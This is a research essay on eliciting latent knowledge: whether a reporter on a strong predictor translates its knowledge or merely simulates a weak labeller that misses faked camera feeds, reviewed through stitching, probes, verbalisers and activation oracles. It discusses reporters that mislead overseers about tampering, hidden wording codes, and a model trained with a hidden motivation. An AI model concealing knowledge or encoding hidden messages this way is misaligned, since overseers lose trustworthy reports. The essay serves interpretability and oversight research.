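An investigator might instead search the trained reporter for a copy of the weak model. Contest entrants proposed searching for a model of human labellers in similar ways, by training another network to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, or by measuring how small a change to the reporter would make it good at predicting people. The investigator has a much more definite target when the labeller is a network instead of a human.

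The Alignment Research Center (ARC) answered that any reporter has more complicated versions that do the same thing but are hard to adapt to any other task. The extreme case is *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a cryptographic method of scrambling programs. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, their scrambled versions are practically impossible to tell apart. Many researchers think such scrambling is possible, and ARC thought simpler kinds would defeat each of these proposals.

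If simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, an obfuscated simulator can still be simpler and faster than a translator. Undoing the obfuscation could be harder than training a new model of the labeller from scratch. Obfuscation also defeats a stronger version of the many-predictors penalty, which also penalised reporters that someone could easily modify to work with other predictors. So someone with all of a reporter's weights still might not be able to recognise how it works.

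This argument is about whether an obfuscated simulator could exist, and it doesn't include an estimate of how often training would produce one. The danger is clearest when training penalises recognisable simulators, because an obfuscated one avoids the penalty. A check that investigators keep out of training creates no pressure to obfuscate, although a network can still be hard to read without it.

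Obfuscation doesn't change a reporter's answers. An obfuscated reporter that copies the weak model still outputs "safe" on the memory trick, so an experimenter who knows that the diamond is gone can still detect the copying by comparing outputs.

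## Matching the internal variables of the two networks

Comparing a reporter's answers with the weak model's requires someone who knows what really happened. An investigator with full access to both networks could avoid the need to label the hard cases by finding the variable that represents the diamond in the weak model, finding its counterpart in the strong predictor, and connecting the two.

The obvious way to match the two networks' variables is to run both on the same inputs and train a map from the strong predictor's activations to the weak model's, but this map can reproduce the weak model's mistakes. On the memory trick, the weak model assigns a 98.9% probability to the diamond being safe. If the training data include that trick, the map learns to turn the strong predictor's representation of a faked feed into the weak model's representation of a safe diamond. The map is then simulating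 the weak model, reproducing thousands of activations instead of one answer. Viteri warned that a map based on which states occur together would lose the information that a sensor had failed. Experiments that stitch layers of one network onto another can have the same problem.

A translation has to match variables by what they stand for. A state of the weak model stands for a faked feed because of what leads to it, what follows from it, and what the camera shows in the meantime. The weak model can represent a faked feed even on inputs where it would never infer one. On the memory trick, a translator has to produce a state that the weak model wouldn't have reached by itself. Recordings of the weak model's activations on that input therefore can't serve as the target.

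### Matching how states change

The earliest attempt that ARC knew of was de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which considers an AI system that replaces its model of the world. For example, the system's goal might be to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its old model defines by the movement of atoms. If the new model is quantum and has no clearly defined atoms, the system needs a map from the new model's states to the old model's before it can apply the goal.

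Each model in the paper has a finite set of hidden states. At every step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and that state determines the probabilities of what the agent senses. De Blanc looked for a pair of maps, φ from new states to old ones and φ⁻¹ from old to new, that come as close as possible to a *bisimulation*, in which either model can stand in for the other. The test has four steps:

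1. Start from a state of the new model.
2. Use φ to find the matching state of the old model.
3. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
4. Use φ⁻¹ to carry that prediction back, and compare it with the new model's own prediction.

The same test applies in the other direction, and matched states should also give similar sensor readings. The total score is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences over all states and actions, and a search looks for the maps with the lowest total.

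De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent's old model of the corridor has four cells, and its new, corrected model has five. The agent can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the best of ten searches, φ matched each end with the same end in the old model and split the middle cell about evenly between the old model's two inner cells. The agent's goal therefore stayed at the right end.

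Christiano and colleagues objected that this method fails when someone has tampered with the sensors. Suppose the world is in state X, but the sensors have been tampered with so that a person would think it was in state Y. The map should send X to "a situation where the sensors look like Y". But the best match for X is Y itself, because the person's model predicts from Y exactly what the sensors will keep showing.

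For example, in a small version of the vault, the only action is to wait an hour, after which the camera either still shows a diamond or shows an empty pedestal from then on.

| Model | State | Chance that the camera still shows a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Strong predictor | Diamond safe | 99% |
| Strong predictor | Stolen, good fake | 99% |
| Strong predictor | Stolen, clumsy fake | 80% |
| Weak model | Diamond safe | 99% |
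| Weak model | Stolen, faked feed | 80% |

Both models also have a state for the empty pedestal. Suppose φ matches the two safe states with each other and the clumsy fake with the weak model's faked feed. The lowest total score is then 1.37 nats if φ sends the good fake to "safe" and 1.46 nats if it sends the good fake to "faked feed". Most of either total arises because two of the strong predictor's states have to share one of the weak model's, and φ⁻¹ can't separate them again. The wrong match wins because the correct one also adds about 0.22 nats, since the good fake lasts longer than any fake that the weak model represents.

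In this example, the strong predictor's safe diamond and good fake also behave identically, so exchanging them wouldn't change any score. An extra action, such as sending a guard into the vault, could tell them apart if both models covered it and the thief hadn't arranged for the guard to see a diamond too. De Blanc didn't claim to have a general solution. The paper describes the method as ad hoc and as needing too much computation for large models.

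### Matching how states respond to edits

Paul Christiano considered a related condition that compares each situation with nearby ones. In his example of the cat and the hacked camera, REAL′ and FAKE′ are the strong predictor's descriptions of the two situations, and REAL and FAKE are the weak model's. The map c keeps the two apart, while c* sends both to REAL. (Strictly, c* gives a distribution with almost all its probability on REAL.)

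It may be hard to tell which map is right from these pairs alone, but the maps differ on nearby situations. REAL′ is close to situations in which the cat sits somewhere else, and FAKE′ is close to situations in which the hack covers only part of the picture, so something looks wrong. The map c sends nearby situations to nearby situations, whereas c* sends FAKE′ to REAL but sends a visibly botched version of the same hack to FAKE.

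Christiano's condition on small changes to the scene uses this difference:

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′))

People can describe the change t in ordinary language, for example as "the camera turns slightly to the left". Changing the scene before translating should give the same result as changing it afterward.

Let t be "the hack fails in one corner of the picture", and start from FAKE′:

- **With c**, changing first gives a hack with a flawed corner, which c translates as FAKE with a flawed corner. Translating first gives FAKE, and f then adds the flaw. The results match.
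- **With c\***, changing first gives a picture with a visible flaw, from which the weak model infers FAKE. Translating first gives REAL, which has no hack to fail, so f leaves it alone. The results differ.

f′ is hard to obtain. If training has to learn f′ as well as the translation, it can learn an f′ that lets c* pass. Such an f′ uses c* to turn FAKE′ into REAL, applies f to REAL, and returns some strong-predictor state that would produce the resulting footage. Christiano couldn't find a way to learn changes in the strong predictor's states without allowing this shortcut. One could define a small change as one altering only a few bits of the strong predictor's description, but he thought such assumptions would be brittle.

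An experimenter with two networks and a simulated vault can get examples of f′ by changing the simulated scene, running the strong predictor again and recording its new state. Doing the same with the weak model would give only what the weak model infers from the new footage. To get f, the experimenter would instead have to edit the weak model's activations to represent FAKE and then see what it predicts. This requires knowing which activations represent FAKE, but examples of obvious hacks might be enough to find them.

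### Learning a map between two state spaces

Viteri proposed to train a map F from the machine's states to the person's by comparing two routes through time. Starting from a machine state s, one route uses the machine's model to predict the next state and then applies F, giving h₁. The other applies F to s and then uses the person's model to predict the next state, giving h₂. Training would minimise

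Dist(h₁, h₂) + λ|U(h₁) − U(h₂)|

Dist is the smallest number of transitions in the person's model that lead from one state to the other. Counting transitions prevents a machine from distorting distances by choosing an odd numerical code for the states. U is the value the person places on a state, and λ sets how much more heavily to penalize an error when it concerns something the person cares about.

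Viteri also wanted F to be reversible. An earlier version used a separate map in each direction, and the two maps could have memorised the machine's states and reproduced them perfectly without translating anything. But a strictly reversible map can't merge states, which is a problem because a weak model usually has fewer states than a strong predictor. In Viteri's own description, F would map many machine states to a single human one.

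The proposal acknowledges that a wrong map could score perfectly. For example, F might swap the states if both models have only Diamond and NoDiamond, or add any constant if both models count upwards by one. Viteri assumed that real models have enough connections between their states to prevent exact ties.

Another weakness resembles ARC's objection to bisimulation. When tampering would fool the person, Viteri expected F to learn a "white lie", a false state from which the person's model correctly predicts the next observation. Tampered states would often have different surroundings from safe ones, which might help to tell them apart. But Viteri was unsure about a case where someone replaces the camera and the controls with a convincing simulation.

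The planned experiment uses a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life. Both models are neural networks that receive a coarse view of the grid, such as the maximum of every 2-by-2 block, and act by flipping cells. The researchers would train the stronger network for longer, learn F, and measure how well they could reconstruct the stronger network's states from the translated ones as the gap between the networks grew.

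Good reconstruction alone wouldn't show that F translates honestly, because a map could preserve a lot of information and still send a tampered state to a safe one. A more direct test would freeze the reading for one block while the cells underneath keep changing, and check whether F follows the cells or the frozen reading.

A commenter objected that the proposal assumes one can find the machine's state and the person's state. That is less of a problem with two networks, since an experimenter can record all the activations of both, but the experimenter still has to work out which activations make up the states that F should connect.

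### Making the predictor think through the weak model

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, tried to make translation useful for the predictor's own task. His design gives part of the predictor's thinking time to a copy of the labeller's network:

1. The strong predictor works on its forecast for a while.
2. An encoder writes the predictor's state into the labeller's network.
3. The labeller's network reasons about the situation in its own terms.
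4. A decoder carries the result back, and the predictor finishes its forecast.
5. The encoder writes the finished state into the labeller's network again, and a reporter reads the answer there.

The labeller's network stays frozen, and everything else trains together. Turner assumed for simplicity that a perfect simulation of the human labeller was available. When the labeller is a weak model, the experimenter already has a perfect simulation of it.

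The hope is that a faithful encoder will lead to better forecasts, because the labeller's network can do some useful reasoning with what the predictor has worked out. If the encoder passes on only what a viewer would conclude from the predicted footage, the time spent running that network is wasted and the forecast gets slightly worse. A faithful encoder would also make the reporter's task simple, because the reporter would only have to read answers from beliefs already in the labeller's terms.

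Turner and several others looked for encoders that would defeat the design. One might translate faithfully while the predictor is still working, then switch to simulation for the final answer. Turner's remedy was to vary the handover time at random and let the labeller's network run for a while before the reporter reads it, so that the encoder couldn't reliably distinguish the two uses. Another encoder might translate faithfully only in situations that a human could understand without help. Turner thought training was unlikely to produce it, but the design doesn't rule it out.

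Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, found the counterexample that Turner accepted as definite. In it, the encoder works out what several imaginary cameras would show and gives those pictures to the labeller's network. During training, this could be about as helpful as a real translation. But some thefts would not show up on the imaginary cameras either. The labeller's network would then receive only pictures of the diamond in place, even though the predictor represented it as gone.

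Another problem was that the labeller's network makes mistakes, so giving it slightly false information might sometimes lead to a better forecast. Leo Gao pointed out that translation probably takes more computation as the predictor grows, while simulating a fixed labeller doesn't. An encoder might use a little computation to simulate the labeller and set the answers, then store its own calculations in the rest of the labeller's network. Turner thought it 90% likely that no simple design of this kind could avoid every counterexample.

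A small weak model would probably make the design less effective. Turner was already concerned that it might fail with an unintelligent human. If the weak model can add almost nothing to the strong predictor's forecast, a faithful encoder barely lowers the loss, so training does little to favor one.

### When almost any map fits

An investigator learns little from a map passing a test that many wrong maps would also pass. The clearest results on this problem concern *causal abstraction*, a formal account of what it means for a network to carry out a simpler algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for interpretability research and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a network's internal workings.

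The usual test copies activations from one run of the network into another. Suppose a researcher thinks that the strong predictor computes whether the diamond is gone, then uses the answer to forecast whether a guard will raise the alarm in the morning. The researcher runs the predictor on a quiet night and on a night with a theft, then copies the activations that supposedly represent "diamond gone" from the theft run into the quiet run. If the hypothesis is right, the forecast for the quiet night should now include an alarm. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps that give the result the hypothesis implies.

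A network may spread one variable across many neurons, so researchers first apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, with a separate group of coordinates for each of the algorithm's variables. They swap values in the new coordinates and then convert back. Most studies allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction.

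They proved that some alignment map will then match any algorithm to any network, as long as five conditions hold:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
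- The network and the algorithm both solve the task.

The result covers swaps that use values from actual inputs, the kind researchers normally test. If different inputs always produce different activations, the activations identify the input, and a powerful enough map can compute any variable of any algorithm from them. If every output is reachable from every layer, the map can also find activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map can therefore perform the algorithm's computation itself, while the network does little more than preserve information about the input.

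Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a task about who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should name Juana. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on the swap test even in untrained models with random weights. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task.

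The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout the model's training, while a linear map's score roughly followed the model's performance. In another experiment, a small network was given two pairs of numbers and had to decide whether the numbers were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Non-linear maps scored over 80% even before the network had learned anything.

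In the vault example, the "algorithm" would be the weak model's variables and the relations between them. A flexible map could itself simulate the weak model. It would recover the plan and the footage from the strong predictor's activations, run the weak model on them, and put the result in the location being tested. The theorem compares only each model's most likely output, so the difference between the weak model's 91% confidence in a diamond on camera and the strong predictor's 100% doesn't matter. A high score from a flexible map is therefore poor evidence of translation.

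Linear maps are much less able to implement a simulator, but they might also be unable to express the correct translation. In the Game of Life example, recognising a single object can require checking a million cells for an exact pattern. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

They suggest paying more attention to how well a map generalises. A map they trained on one set of names had low accuracy on different names, which suggests that it had memorised details of the training examples. Testing on new inputs is a good way to catch memorisation, but it wouldn't catch a weak-model simulator. A simulator can run the weak model on any new footage, so it generalises well even to inputs where it gives the wrong answer.

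### Why true answers are cheap

A critic of ARC's approach reached a similar conclusion using mathematical logic. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an *interpretation*, which specifies what its words refer to. From this point of view, training a reporter is a search for an interpretation of the predictor's internals that makes the labeller's answers true. Many interpretations may make them true. For example, "diamond" could refer to the predictor's variable for eggs if eggs and diamonds happened to follow the same pattern in the training data.

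More data would eliminate most coincidences of that kind, but it would not eliminate a reporter that works out what the labeller would say and then constructs an interpretation to fit. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation, and the predictor's many parameters provide plenty of things for the reporter's words to refer to. A reporter whose answers are all "true" of the predictor's internals may therefore still be useless unless "diamond" refers to the right thing.

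Christiano and colleagues had a similar concern about interpretability research. If one neuron represents the diamond, researchers can find it and check how it relates to other neurons. But if the diamond corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals, a reporter can essentially create the structure that researchers hope to find.

The critic suggested training the reporter to imitate interpretability experts, who would start with small parts of the predictor and work up to the questions that matter. The experts would also follow the predictor throughout its training, to identify each concept when it first appeared and track it as the network became more complex. An experimenter could follow two networks in the same way by saving copies of both at regular intervals. The reporter would still learn any systematic mistakes the experts made.

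### Variables that both models must contain

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents identifies variables that the strong predictor must contain in some form, rather than testing a proposed map. The theorem applies when both models make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, and each model has a latent variable that accounts for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. If the weak model's latent can also be determined from either observation alone, it is a natural latent and must be a function of the strong predictor's latent.

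If the strong predictor's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other. The two then contain the same information, so there is only one variable to find, however each network stores it. Wentworth and Lorell also argue that a network with limited capacity for passing information between parts of its calculation should tend to represent a natural latent, because it is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂.

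The conditions also rule out the swap in Viteri's example. Suppose X₁ is the reading of a scale under the pedestal, and a heavy reading always means the diamond is there. A state in which the strong predictor expects a heavy reading can't correspond to NoDiamond. The observations determine which values correspond, but only if the observations are reliable.

### Testing the theorem on a faked camera

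Let X₁ be the camera picture and X₂ the reading of the scale, and suppose that the thief can fake the picture but not the reading. The weak model's probabilities are the same as before:

| What happens | Probability | Camera | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | 0.90 | Diamond | Heavy |
| Stolen in plain view | 0.09 | Empty pedestal | Light |
| Stolen behind a faked feed | 0.01 | Diamond | Light |

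The latent variable is whether the diamond is gone. Once we know this, the scale reading is certain, so the two observations are independent given the latent variable. We can also determine the latent variable from the scale alone, but not from the camera alone, because there is a 1.1% chance that the diamond has been stolen even when the picture shows it.

Any chance of a faked feed, however small, rules out an exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the two observations are otherwise independent. On a safe night, the value for "diamond" must equal the value for "heavy". When the feed is faked, "diamond" must also match "light", and in a plain theft "empty pedestal" must match "light" too. All four values are therefore the same, so the functions contain no information.

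The approximate version of the theorem still applies. As before, the camera reduces the average uncertainty about whether the diamond is gone from 0.47 bits to 0.08 bits, so the theorem guarantees that the strong predictor's latent leaves at most 0.08 bits.

A latent that records only the camera picture would also satisfy the theorem. Once the picture is known, the camera provides no further information about the scale, so the two observations are independent, as the theorem requires. The latent leaves exactly 0.08 bits of uncertainty, all of it about whether a picture of a diamond is genuine. The strong predictor could therefore meet the guarantee with a variable that misses every theft hidden by a faked feed.

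The average also depends on how common such thefts are. If a search for plans favoured tampering and raised the share of faked feeds from 1% to 30%, replacing safe nights, the camera would leave 0.83 bits of uncertainty instead of 0.08. A variable that looked almost natural in training would no longer be close to natural in use.

This suggests a test. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* proves that if a variable is approximately natural over a mixture of distributions and stays so when the proportions change, it is also approximately natural over each distribution in the mixture. The post's example is a weighted average of several models of share prices, from which one can estimate general market conditions. If one of the models just returns random prices, the estimate stops working when that model gets more weight.

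Nights with a faked feed are like the intern's model. An experimenter could make them more common, and "diamond in the room" would then no longer be natural over the camera and the scale. This failure would show that the camera isn't always a reliable guide to the diamond.

However, the test can select the wrong variable. If X₁ and X₂ are two frames from the same faked feed, both show a diamond, so "diamond on camera" passes no matter how common fakes are, while "diamond in the room" fails. To select the variable people care about, both observations must depend on the diamond itself, as readings from two scales that the thief can't reach would. Such instruments are easy to add to a simulated vault, though both networks would have to learn to predict their readings. A real vault would again need extra sensors, which ARC wanted to avoid relying on.

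The two models' forecasts of the observations also won't match exactly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* examines approximate matches and finds that mixing in a very small amount of another distribution can break the guarantee. A commenter on the post questioned whether two systems trained on somewhat different data would differ in this way. They might in the vault, if the weak model was trained only on genuine footage and one in a thousand of the strong predictor's training nights had a faked feed. The two would then differ by a tiny mixture made up entirely of the nights on which translation matters.

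## Experiments that map one network's internals onto another's

Many researchers have fitted maps between pairs of real networks, and the maps often work well on ordinary inputs. Few of these experiments included disagreement inputs, so most of the good results are consistent with either simulation or translation.

### Joining two networks in the middle

In *model stitching*, an experimenter joins the first part of one trained network to the last part of another:

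1. Freeze both networks so that their weights can't change.
2. Run an input through the early layers of the first network and record the activations.
3. Pass those activations through a small trained map, the *stitching layer*.
4. Feed the result into the middle of the second network, and let its remaining layers compute an answer.

If the joined network does almost as well as the second network alone, the first network's activations must contain what the second network's later layers need. The stitching layer is usually *affine*, which means it multiplies the activations by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. Researchers keep it simple because a powerful map could do the computation itself, as flexible alignment maps do in causal abstraction. In the vault example, the strong predictor would supply the early layers, and the weak model's later layers would answer the question about the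 diamond.

Researchers commonly train the stitching layer in one of two ways. *Task loss matching* adjusts the layer until the joined network gives the right final answers. *Direct matching* brings the mapped activations as close as possible to the second network's own activations on the same input, without using the final answers.

Task loss matching can use either the true labels or the second network's outputs as targets. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) tried both and found that the results were highly correlated. In the vault, true labels would reward translation and the weak model's answers would reward simulation. The two targets are nearly the same when the second network is usually right, so such an experiment can't distinguish the two strategies.

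### High scores without matching representations

A similarity measure should at least rate a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) tested this on two types of image classifier, a convolutional network with eight blocks of layers and a vision transformer with twelve. They trained ten networks of each type on small photographs, then stitched each network to itself and to the others at every pair of blocks. The table shows how often the best-scoring block was the correct one.

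| Training of the map | Same network, convolutional | Same network, transformer | Different network, convolutional | Different network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On final answers | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| On activations | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |

Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for the convolutional networks and 8.3% for the transformers, so neither method was much use for finding the corresponding block in a different transformer. Within a single network, only the maps trained on final answers failed the test. They had started out as directly matched maps and would have passed before being trained on the answers.

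Balogh and Jelasity suspected that these maps produced activations the second network never produces itself. They trained a detector of unusual activations for each block, and it often separated the mapped activations from normal ones completely, even though the joined networks were still mostly very accurate. A map trained on outputs can therefore score well without matching representations, by producing an unnatural pattern that pushes the later layers towards the right answer. Direct matching scored well only when the mapped activations looked normal.

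A low output-trained score is still informative, because a map's failure even with this freedom is good evidence that the representations are incompatible. Balogh and Jelasity tested only image classifiers, and they didn't separately test images on which the two networks disagreed.

Direct matching can still copy the weak model's mistakes on disagreement inputs, but whether it does can depend on the data used to fit the map. Suppose the strong predictor represents "the feed is faked" by a number k and "the thief used the memory trick" by a number m, each either 0 or 1. The weak model has one number, w, for a faked feed. It is 1 for obvious hacks but stays at 0 for the memory trick. An affine map predicts w as

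w ≈ a·k + b·m + d

If the data include the memory trick, the best fit is a = 1, b = −1 and d = 0, which reproduces the weak model's mistake exactly. If the data include only honest nights and obvious hacks, m is always 0, so the data don't determine b. *Ridge regression*, a common way to fit such maps, penalises large coefficients and so sets b to 0. The map then gives a value close to 1 on the memory trick, which correctly indicates a faked feed.

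An experimenter could therefore get a translation by fitting the map only on inputs where the two models agree, then testing it on inputs where they disagree. This works only if the strong predictor uses k for the memory trick as well as for obvious hacks. If it represented the trick only by m, the map would fail to detect the theft.

### Carrying concepts between small and large models

In language models, many concepts correspond roughly to directions in activation space. Linear probes detect a concept along such a direction, while *steering* shifts activations along it to make the output express the concept more. An affine map between two models' activations can convert a direction in one model into a direction in the other.

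Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted one map in each direction between a smaller and a larger model from the same family. They used direct matching, with an added penalty when mapping an activation across and back failed to recover it. They then measured the joined networks' loss (lower is better) when predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one.

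| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Larger into smaller | Smaller into larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 4.21 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.35 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 2.73 | 3.28 |

A translator has to map from the larger model into the smaller one. In that direction, the loss was 8% to 17% higher than the smaller model's own, so the larger model's extra knowledge gave no visible benefit. Direct matching gives little reason to expect one, because a perfect fit would reproduce the smaller model's activations and therefore its loss.

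Transferring a probe from one model to another worked better. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia 70M, mapped the activations of Pythia 160M into the smaller model's space, and applied the same probes there. Averaged over eight yes-or-no classification datasets, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. A reporter could work the same way, reading the strong predictor's state with a probe for the weak model's concept. But the datasets were ordinary text classification tasks, and the test didn't isolate texts that the two models understood differently.

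Steering directions transferred between the 2B and 9B Gemma models could sometimes make the model answer in another language when the prompt hadn't asked for it. For some languages, the transferred direction worked about as well as one computed in the steered model itself, and for others it hardly worked. Directions for more common languages tended to transfer better. Results were weaker for instructions about the format of an answer.

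Chen and colleagues also studied which features transfer, using *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once. They had a language model rewrite sentences to keep their structure but change their meaning. A feature that responded to the last comma in a list would still respond after the rewriting, while one that responded to food would not. In GPT-2, the structural features transferred fairly consistently, while features tied to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. "Diamond" and "stolen" are concepts tied to meaning, so a map with a good average score may still transfer them badly.

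Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, found that affine maps could transfer steering directions from Gemma-2 2B to Gemma-2 9B. In one example, a direction mapped from the smaller model made the larger one continue an unrelated passage by writing about dogs. They proposed that models trained on the same data share a set of features, which each model represents in its own coordinates. If both models activate the same features equally strongly on every input, an affine map can convert one model's activations into the other's.

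Disagreement inputs break that condition, because the strong predictor activates "faked feed" and the weak model doesn't. If the shared features exist, a map between the two coordinate systems would still carry "faked feed" across, as it did in the example with k and m. That would be translation, but the steering experiments didn't test it. The researchers also pointed out that several maps may fit equally well, particularly when the source model has fewer dimensions than the target.

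Some maps are built without the weak model's activations, so they avoid its mistakes on particular inputs. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) matched the vectors that two models use to score each possible output token, and used the resulting map to transfer steering directions from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. In most cases the transferred directions had effects similar to the originals. This shows that a transferred direction can influence a larger model's behaviour, but a disagreement test would have to check whether the smaller model's concept can be used to read out knowledge that only the larger model has.

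Reading and steering need different maps, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains. Let h_A and h_B be the activations of models A and B on the same text, and suppose that h_A ≈ M·h_B + b. A probe w for model A then becomes

w·h_A ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_B + w·b

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. The probe Mᵀw can therefore read the concept in model B. Steering model B instead requires a map fitted in the opposite direction, from A to B, and the two maps aren't inverses of each other when the models have different sizes. A direction that successfully steers the strong predictor towards "the diamond is gone" may therefore be the wrong one for reading whether the predictor has inferred a theft.

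The paper fits its maps on neutral text without concept labels, so it doesn't train them on the concept's test examples. Its transfer tests measure how a direction affects the second model, but they don't show whether the two models represent the concept in the same way. They also don't compare texts on which one model is right about the concept and the other is wrong.

### Answering from the text instead of the activations

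One language model, the *verbaliser*, can describe the activations of another, the *target*, in words instead of mapping them onto other activations. In the vault example, the target would be the strong predictor, and the verbaliser's answers would correspond to the reporter's.

A verbaliser can answer correctly without finding out what the target knows. It can infer from the activations what text the target was reading, discard everything else, and answer from its own knowledge. This is the same as the map c*, but with text instead of footage. For example, if the target has read a question about Alice, the verbaliser may recover her name and then make its own guess about where she comes from.

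Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether this was happening in two methods, using language models with 8 billion parameters. *Patchscopes* inserts one of the target's activations into the verbaliser while the verbaliser processes a prompt, usually without extra training. *Latent Interpretation Tuning* (LIT) trains the verbaliser to answer questions and gives it the target's activations for the whole text.

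The first experiment used facts that both models had probably learned, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the same model the original text and the question, with no activations. On Llama 3, the baseline and LIT both averaged 64%, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. On Ministral, the figures were 68% for the baseline, 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes.

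They next trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations. An ordinary Llama 3 given only the reconstruction also averaged about 64%. A verbaliser could therefore match LIT's score by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge, although this doesn't prove that LIT works that way.

Neither experiment included disagreement inputs, so Li and colleagues created some by training the target on facts about invented people. The verbaliser didn't learn these facts. There were three versions of the dataset, each covering six attributes such as country and favourite food:

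- **Original.** The attributes fit stereotypes associated with the person's name. LIT got the country right 72% of the time, but the baseline got 36% without any knowledge of the person.
- **Shuffled.** The same kinds of attributes are assigned to people without regard to their names. LIT scored between 0% and 8% on each attribute. When the verbaliser read the activations of a target trained on these facts, its answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned.
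- **Fantasy.** Both the people and the attributes are invented. LIT and Patchscopes scored 0% on every attribute, although the target had learned the facts.

The shuffled version is probably the fairest test of translation. In the fantasy version, the verbaliser might have failed because it had no concept of an invented food or country, which even a good translator would struggle to name. A shuffled answer such as an ordinary country is already in the verbaliser's vocabulary. (Patchscopes did better on shuffled sports and games, at 24% and 27%, but it gets credit if any of many outputs contains the answer, and those categories have few likely answers.)

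Li and colleagues then taught the fantasy facts to the verbaliser as well, in a version with at most ten possible answers per attribute. LIT now averaged about 24% over the six attributes when the verbaliser was given activations from a target that had learned the facts, and about 27% when the target had not. Patchscopes also did no better when the target knew the facts (35%) than when it didn't (37%). Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, but the target's knowledge made no visible difference.

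These experiments clearly separate translation from simulation, and the verbalisers mostly behaved like simulators. Li and colleagues tested only two methods in detail, on fairly small models, so newer systems might do better. They suggested that future tests use inputs on which the target and the verbaliser give different answers on their own. If the verbaliser changes its answer when it receives the target's activations, that is a sign it is reading them.

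### Activation oracles

*Activation Oracles* (2025) takes up this challenge with a verbaliser trained on a wider range of questions. An activation oracle takes another model's activations and any question in ordinary language. Its tests include questions about knowledge that the target gained through fine-tuning and that the prompt doesn't mention. The oracle never saw a fine-tuned model's activations in training. These tests count as disagreement cases here because an oracle that only reconstructs the prompt would have no basis for a correct answer.

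However, part of the standard training may encourage reconstruction. One training task is to predict the text before or after a sequence of activations, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). The paper says oracles are hard to evaluate partly because of *text inversion*, in which they answer from reconstructed text. It tries to improve oracles with better conversational data and activations from several layers and positions. Those changes may produce better answers, but a benchmark still needs hidden facts to show where the answers came from.

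An oracle's answer can also disagree with the target's activations by leaving out a concept they represent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. So if an oracle doesn't mention a theft, an investigator can't conclude that the strong predictor has no representation of one.

### Descriptions that can reconstruct an activation

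A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) learns to explain a model's activations in words without being given correct explanations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built each NLA from two language models that start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a written explanation, and the reconstructor turns that explanation back into an activation ĥ. Reinforcement learning trains them together to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².

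The reconstructor sees only the explanation, so the explanation has to contain information about the activation, but it doesn't have to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction shows only that a description is good enough to identify an activation. Suppose the verbaliser writes "the diamond is safe and the picture is sharp" when the camera feed is real and "the diamond is safe and the picture is very sharp" when it is faked. The reconstructor can learn to turn each sentence into the right activation, even though the second sentence is false about the diamond. This resembles the wording codes that ARC feared in its prize contest.

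Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, but they found the explanations became more informative as training progressed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), but without the training data that instilled the motivation, identified it 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

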